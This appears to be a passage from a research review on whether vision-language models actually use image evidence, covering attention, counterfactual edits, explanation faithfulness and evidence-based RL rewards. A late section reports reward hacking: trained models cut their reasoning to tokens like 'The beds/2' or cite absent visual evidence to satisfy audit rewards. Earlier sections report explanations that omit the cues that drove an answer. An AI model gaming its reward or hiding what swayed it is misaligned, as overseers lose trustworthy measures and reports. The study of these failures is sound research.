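A heat map centred on the right object may not be a good reason to trust the answer. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested a version of this idea on three small VLMs. Across 3,090 answers, the correlation between correctness and the number of separate areas the attention covered was 0.001. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The models therefore needed something in those patches, although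 masking a random 30% might also lower accuracy.

Liu and colleagues used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The later layers of the VLMs attended more to this region than to the rest of the image, even when the models answered incorrectly. The researchers call this "seeing but not believing". They then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the questions again. Exact-match accuracy rose in all eight models, by 5.7 points on average.

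LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved the most, from 38.5% to 49.6%. But the researchers had trouble extracting its attention, so they used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to darken the images given to LLaVA-NeXT. The gain shows that highlighting the right region helps LLaVA-NeXT, not that LLaVA-NeXT had already found it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4% to 78.4% with its own attention.

A model can also attend to part of an image without seeing what is there. For example, its encoder may have recorded a line of small print too coarsely to read. In a preliminary test by Vo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered parts of flags, car logos and three-legged birds but often gave a wrong answer, such as the usual number. It may not have seen the alterations clearly enough to answer correctly. *Anchored, Not Graded* and other studies that probed for the fact in question provide better evidence that a model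 had the information and didn't use it.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined how attention changes during reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding success. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three simple games and a search for objects in simulated rooms. In one game, FrozenLake, the model has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1%, and it also got better at counting the holes in a picture.

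To find where the improvement arose, the researchers trained small networks to predict the number of holes from the model's activations. The networks' accuracy on the vision encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout the model's training. On a middle layer of the language model, it rose from 80.6% to a peak of 93.3%. The average attention to a visual token, relative to the average for all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358.

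They then tested whether increasing attention to the image could improve the answers without training. In the later layers of the original model, they added a constant to the attention scores of all visual tokens. This raised accuracy at counting holes in FrozenLake from 28.9% to 33.9%, while favouring the text tokens lowered it to 23.3%. On the other three tasks, favouring the visual tokens raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The effects are small. The FrozenLake percentages fit a test of 180 questions, in which case the gain was nine correct answers.

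The paper's title goes beyond this evidence. The researchers measured how much attention went to the image as a whole, and their constant treated every visual token equally, so neither result shows that RL taught the model *where* in the image to attend. The phrase "not how to perceive" is based on the encoder's results, which stayed flat. But the language model's layers came to represent the number of holes more clearly, which could reasonably count as better perception.

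### Changing the evidence that an explanation cites

A written reason is a more specific claim than a heat map. If a model says that an object is a tennis racket because it has strings, we can test that reason by replacing the strings with a solid surface and asking again. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) automated this test for 300 image-question pairs. A language model picked out up to two pieces of evidence from each explanation, an image editor altered them, and software checked that little else had changed.

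The answer doesn't always have to change when the image is edited. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for "car", but the new explanation must not cite headlights. A response passes only if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited image.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60% of the tests, the most of the six VLMs, and the others passed between 44% and 57%. All six did worst on questions about 3D space, where Gemini passed 43% and Gemma3-27B passed 22%. When two people agreed on a verdict, the automated judge matched them 94% of the time. But using a different judge lowered Gemini's overall score by about six points.

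When a model fails, its response doesn't fit the new image, perhaps only because the model misread the edit. Passing doesn't show that the stated reason produced the answer, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, because the model could have invented the reason afterwards.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, started from the image instead of the explanation. They removed one object from each image and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

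shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

If removing an object from the image lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises that of "no" from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. Informative explanations should mention the object more often when the shift is large. Across eight VLMs and 2,841 image pairs from one dataset, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged 0.20 when the models reasoned before answering and 0.30 when they answered before explaining. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.26.

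Surprisingly, explanations written after the answer did better, though random variation may account for some of the difference. In a control on one model, the editor redrew the image without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, the average shift was 0.079, compared with 0.138 when the object was removed. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. With reasoning first, then, redrawing alone produced a shift more than half as large as removing the object did, and such noise would weaken any correlation between the shift and what the explanation mentions.

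### Inserting a misleading cue or editing the reasoning

Another test adds a cue that favours a wrong answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that VLMs mentioned subtle cues in the image less often than explicit cues in the text.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested whether models that mention a cue are less likely to follow it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 scenes of polygons whose colours it had identified correctly, then added visual marks indicating a wrong colour. In a second condition, they also added a text hint for the same wrong colour.

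| Cues | Chose the endorsed wrong colour | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 (88%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Marks and text hint | 49 of 50 (98%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

Counting only the unexplained errors would make the second condition look much safer, although the model was wrong more often in it. In 35 of its 49 errors there, the model mentioned the text hint but not the marks. Three newer commercial models followed the cues less often on polygons, in 12 of 34, 15 of 36 and 20 of 42 scenes.

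The third approach is to edit the written reasoning and let the model finish. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, the models' predictions changed considerably when the researchers altered the written steps, but hardly at all when they corrupted the visual material. The answer may depend on the written argument, or the model may only be copying an answer stated in it.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a model's written reasoning from the effect of the answer it contains, using 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. With its original reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 6% of the time. Replacing that reasoning with what it had written when there were no cues raised accuracy to 60%. Supplying only the answer it had given without the cues raised accuracy to 76%, while supplying the reasoning with the answer removed gave 2%. The model mostly followed the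 suggested answer. With the answer removed, however, the reasoning contained little besides general strategy, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a detailed argument that stopped short of the answer.

### Testing one explanation about light

Suppose a photograph shows a vase on a table. A VLM gives a 90% probability that the light comes from the left, "because the shadow falls right". The vase is also brighter on its left side, so the model could have used the shading instead of the shadow.

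| Alteration | Result that supports the reason | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the shadow so that it falls left | "Left" becomes much less likely, and the explanation gives the shadow's new direction | "Left" stays near 90%, and the explanation still says that the shadow falls right |
| Even out the vase's shading but keep the shadow | "Left" stays near 90% | "Left" falls to about 50% |
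| Move a dark stain of the same size on the tablecloth | "Left" stays near 90% | "Left" falls as far as it did when the shadow turned |
| Add a caption that puts the light on the right | "Left" stays near 90% | The answer becomes "right", and the explanation doesn't mention the caption |

Turning the shadow makes it conflict with the shading, so a good model might become less confident in "left" without switching to "right". The test therefore needs to record probabilities as well as answers. Removing the shadow is less informative, because the model could still correctly answer "left" from the shading. The removal would count against the explanation only if the model still cited the missing shadow.

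We could also change the written reason to "the shadow falls left" and let the model continue. If its answer switched to "right", that would suggest that the answer follows from the written reason. If its answer stayed "left", the model might have ignored the written reason, or it might have used the image again to correct the false statement.

### Why an incomplete explanation can still be useful

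The model might have used both the shadow and the shading but mentioned only the shadow. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that tests with inserted cues often wrongly classify this kind of omission as unfaithfulness. A short text can't describe everything a network computes. In some of the language models they studied, more than half the explanations that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a cue could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it. Their experiments didn't include images, but the argument applies equally to VLMs.

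In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning isn't enough to understand a model unless someone verifies it, but they recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. A reason like "The shadow falls right" is still useful because anyone can compare it with the photograph, and a tester can use it to decide which part of the image to alter first.

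## Can models be made to rely on the evidence?

If a diagnosis is right, acting on the proposed cause should change the model's answers in a predictable way. Suppose a VLM calls a steel kettle plastic, and the diagnosis is that the kettle is too small in the photograph for the model to make out its reflections. An enlarged view should then correct the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the cause is probably something else.

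A successful repair is weaker evidence, because it may work for another reason. Enlarging the kettle might only cue the model to answer that the material is unusual, and the model would then also start giving wrong answers about ordinary kettles. So a repair needs testing on the cases the model already got right as well as on its mistakes.

### Showing the model an enlarged view

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tried this kind of repair on eight VLMs. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images of five kinds: objects with an expected part missing, objects with the wrong number of parts, changed fashion logos, everyday objects with an unusual feature, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. They recorded both the correct answer and the answer the usual case would suggest, to separate errors that followed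 a prior from other errors. Their prompts also mentioned the usual case, which makes the test harder than an ordinary question.

A second set of tests, PriVE-Tools, keeps the image and question the same and adds a view of the altered region. The view is a box around the region, an outline of it, a crop, or a zoom panel that shows the whole picture beside an enlarged part. The table gives accuracy without these views and the change in accuracy on the altered images from adding a crop or zoom panel.

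| Model | Original images | Altered images | With crop | With zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | −1.6 | −0.7 |
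| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | −7.2 | −5.2 |

The views improved the two commercial models' performance but mostly worsened that of the open models. Some of the commercial models' errors may therefore come from trouble finding or resolving the altered detail. That can't be the main problem for the open models, unless the extra picture itself caused errors.

The effect also depended on the type of question. Crops raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on everyday objects. On counting, where GPT-5 had given the usual number for 84.5% of the altered images, zoom panels lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. On brain scans, zoom panels reduced answers that followed the prior by 10.5 points, but only about half of that drop went to correct answers, and the rest went to unclear or noncommittal ones.

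Showing the original picture beside the altered one raised accuracy in more models (seven of the eight). But it lowered average accuracy by 17.4 points on objects with a missing part, perhaps because the intact object reinforced the models' prior.

The comparison of crops and zoom panels covers only the altered images, so we can't rule out that the crops and panels worked as hints. A tendency to report something unusual can raise scores on these images. Gemma-3-12B was right about 66.8% of the altered brain scans but only 31.1% of the originals, as we would expect from a model that often reports a mismatch whether or not there is one. Adding the same crops to the original images would show whether they helped the commercial models tell altered images from originals or only made them report mismatches more often.

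### Rewarding answers that depend on the right region

Researchers can train a model to rely on the evidence instead of helping it when it answers a question. *Evidence-RL* (2026) does this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model guessed it or based it on the image.

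To tell them apart, the method takes a box around an object from existing annotations and replaces the visual tokens inside it with the average of neighbouring tokens. It measures how far this lowers the log-probability of the response, then does the same for three other regions of equal area. With s for the fall caused by a region, the evidence margin is

m = tanh((s_object − mean of s_other) / (standard deviation of s_other + ε))

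where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward combines this margin with a score A for correctness:

R = A × ½ × (1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1 × m

Suppose two responses are correct, with A = 0.68, and neutralising the three other regions lowers the log-probability of each response by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.1). For the first response, neutralising the object cuts the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, a fall of 1.39 in natural log-probability. The margin is almost exactly 1, and the reward is 0.68 × 1.00 + 0.10 = 0.78. For the second, the fall is only 0.185, slightly less than the mean for the other regions. The margin is −0.15, and the reward is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.015 = 0.11.

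These two rewards match an example in the paper, where both responses give four as the number of wheels on a car. One reaches that answer by assuming two wheels at the front and two at the back, and the other by finding one at the front, two at the back and a spare.

The formula measures the object's effect relative to the spread of only three other values, so a small effect can earn the full reward. If the other regions cause falls of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 and the object causes a fall of 0.020, the margin is again almost 1 when ε is negligible. The response would then earn the full reward even though neutralising the object lowered the response's probability by only 2%.

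The boxes also mark the evidence only roughly. Before training, the object's region mattered more than the average of the other regions in 63.4% of counting questions and 55.0% of questions about whether an object was present.

The researchers trained four models on questions about attributes, counting and spatial relations, then tested them on nine benchmarks. None of the 36 scores fell. The table shows the mean over the nine benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, and the result on one of them, FREAK. That benchmark includes pictures that contradict common expectations, such as glasses with one arm.

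| Model | Mean before | Mean after | FREAK before | FREAK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.7% | 60.3% | 11.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.2% | 67.1% | 12.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 71.9% | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.5% | 73.8% | 10.0% | 23.1% |

To measure the evidence margin's contribution, the researchers trained a control, using Qwen3.5-9B and the same data but rewarding only correctness. Its mean score was 61.2%, 12.6 points lower than with the evidence margin. But much of that difference arose because training damaged the control. Its score on MMMU, a benchmark of university subjects, fell from 66.2% to 36.0%, so something evidently went wrong in its training besides the lack of encouragement to look at the image.

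FREAK gives a cleaner comparison because the control improved there too, from 10.0% to 18.7%. The evidence margin added another 4.4 points, so about two thirds of the total gain on these pictures didn't require it.

Qwen3.5-9B's starting score on VLMsAreBlind, a set of simple visual tasks, also looks wrong. The paper gives it as 46.44%, exactly the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. All the retrained versions of Qwen3.5-9B scored between 69% and 73%, even one that scored very poorly on most other benchmarks. If the 46.44% is a copying error, most of the apparent 27-point gain may not be real. Leaving out this benchmark reduces the model's mean gain from 11.3 to 9.4 points.

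### Four questions about each picture

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) varied the question instead of the image. They took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It based one on the original question, one on a set of simpler sub-questions, one on the original question together with sub-questions from a chat, and one on the image alone. They reasoned that a question written from the image would give away less in its wording.

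All 11 VLMs did worst on the fourth kind of question. GPT-5 mini fell from 61.1% on the original questions to 33.3%, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. The paper describes open models as falling furthest, but Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, scored highest on these questions, at 42.0%.

The drop is weak evidence that the models relied on wording, because they could hardly answer the original questions from the text either. Without images, Qwen3.5-9B scored 8.7% on the original questions and 3.9% on those written from the image. That 4.8-point difference can't account for the 27.3-point drop with images. The new questions were probably just harder. They may also have been less reliable, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for them, compared with 12–22% for the other kinds.

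Singla and colleagues then tried to fix the problem when asking the question, by giving the models a worked example about the same image for the three kinds of question based on text. The most suitable example raised accuracy by 8.0 to 18.5 points. The researchers infer that the models had lacked visual grounding, but the examples included correct answers, so the gain may come from reading those answers. For instance, a model told how many red and blue cups are in a picture can work out the total without counting either.

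Their second fix was to train Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, separately for each kind of question. They gave a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the right format.

| Questions based on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Sub-questions | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Original question and chat | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% |

The researchers acknowledge that some of these gains may come from better formatting. They put more weight on 200 questions from other sources, on which accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. They conclude that training reduced reliance on textual priors. However, the reward didn't distinguish answers that used the image from those that didn't, and they didn't repeat the no-image test on the trained models. The 200 questions included 40 designed to detect reliance on priors, but they don't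 report the score on those separately.

### Training on grey pictures

A model can improve on questions about images without learning anything from images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with GRPO, then repeated the training with every diagram replaced by a plain grey picture. They tested both versions with real diagrams. Training on real diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 points, and training on grey pictures raised it by 12.5, about half as much. For the 7B model, grey pictures produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. Part of the improvement that Singla and colleagues reported could therefore have come about without learning from images, and training the same model on grey pictures would show how much.

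A model's scores can even rise while its vision gets worse. When Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for longer on real diagrams, its accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to about 44%. They also showed it pairs of plots in which one point had moved and asked for a coordinate of that point in each plot. The share of pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

They then designed training questions that can't be answered without looking at the image. A typical one asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. In the second version of the plot, the lowest point has moved sideways, which changes the answer to the same question from −1 to 6. They trained the 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey pictures for 30 steps produced almost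 no gain.

The reward was still only for correctness and format, but the model could no longer earn the correctness reward from the text. This supports their explanation that ordinary training improves other skills because the questions allow it. However, these plots are far simpler than photographs and contain no familiar objects about which the model has strong priors.

### Learning to satisfy the measure

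A model rewarded on an audit measure may learn to raise the measure without learning what it was meant to detect. In *Evidence-RL*, one version of the reward averaged the evidence margin over every token of the written reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. Words such as "the" and "let's" depend little on the image, so the model could raise its average by leaving them out. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. Asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds/2". The model trained with this version earned higher rewards during training but improved slightly less on the nine benchmarks.

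Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* when they rewarded models for citing visual evidence. The models had to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about a picture, and a program checked their responses for keywords. A separate VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each response exploited the reward instead of doing the task. For a 2-billion-parameter model, adding the keyword check for visual evidence raised the share of responses judged to exploit the reward from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. Models could get the reward by naming things without checking that they were in the picture.

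On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the keyword check with a VLM that judged whether the evidence was really there. But they used Qwen3-VL-235B for this too. If it also judged the final results, the models may partly have learned to produce what it accepts.

Models might game the standard version of *Evidence-RL* in a subtler way. It rewards responses whose final answer becomes less likely when the object's tokens are replaced. A model could learn to write a sentence about the object that makes the answer depend on that region, even if the region isn't enough to answer the question. Measuring the same margin again after training wouldn't reveal this, because the training raised that margin directly.

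A held-out test should therefore use a kind of change that the reward did not use. A tester could edit pixels instead of tokens to make a counterfactual image and a matched control, and give credit only if the model answers correctly for all three images, including the original. If training raised the evidence margin but not the score on this test, the model would have learned to satisfy the measure rather than to rely more on the image.

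*Evidence-RL* didn't run this test. Its results on FREAK come closest, since training didn't use those pictures, but the paper reports overall accuracy and not whether answers change correctly between matched pictures. It also describes the trained model answering "Cannot determine from image" when asked about the mass of a cement truck and shown a blank picture. That is encouraging, although a few examples can't establish how often it happens. Ye and colleagues did test matched pairs, including pairs in which the answer should stay the same, and their grey-picture control shows that the gain came from images. But their reward contained no audit measure, so their results don't show whether a model trained on one would pass the test.

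### Repairs for lighting and materials

None of these training studies tested whether a model became better at judging light direction or recognising materials. Some questions in PriVE-Bench and *Evidence-RL* concern object colours, but neither study varied the lighting. The main fix aimed at lighting is still Morita and colleagues' method, which uses an image editor to draw the missing shadow for the VLM to read and leaves the VLM itself unchanged.

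The *Evidence-RL* reward would be difficult to apply to lighting, because the evidence is rarely confined to one object. If a vase has a bright left side and casts a shadow to the right, a model that uses both cues will still answer that the light comes from the left when either is hidden. Neutralising the shadow would barely lower the probability of that answer, so a faithful response could earn a low reward. A box around the vase might also leave out most of the shadow.

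Ye and colleagues' approach avoids this problem because nobody has to mark the evidence. A researcher could render the same room with the lamp in several positions, ask the model where the light comes from, and reward only correct answers. With eight equally common directions, a model that ignored the picture would be right 12.5% of the time. Training a second model on grey pictures would show how much of any gain came from using the image. The final test would need real photographs, because Chen's probe for light direction worked on rendered faces but failed on real ones.
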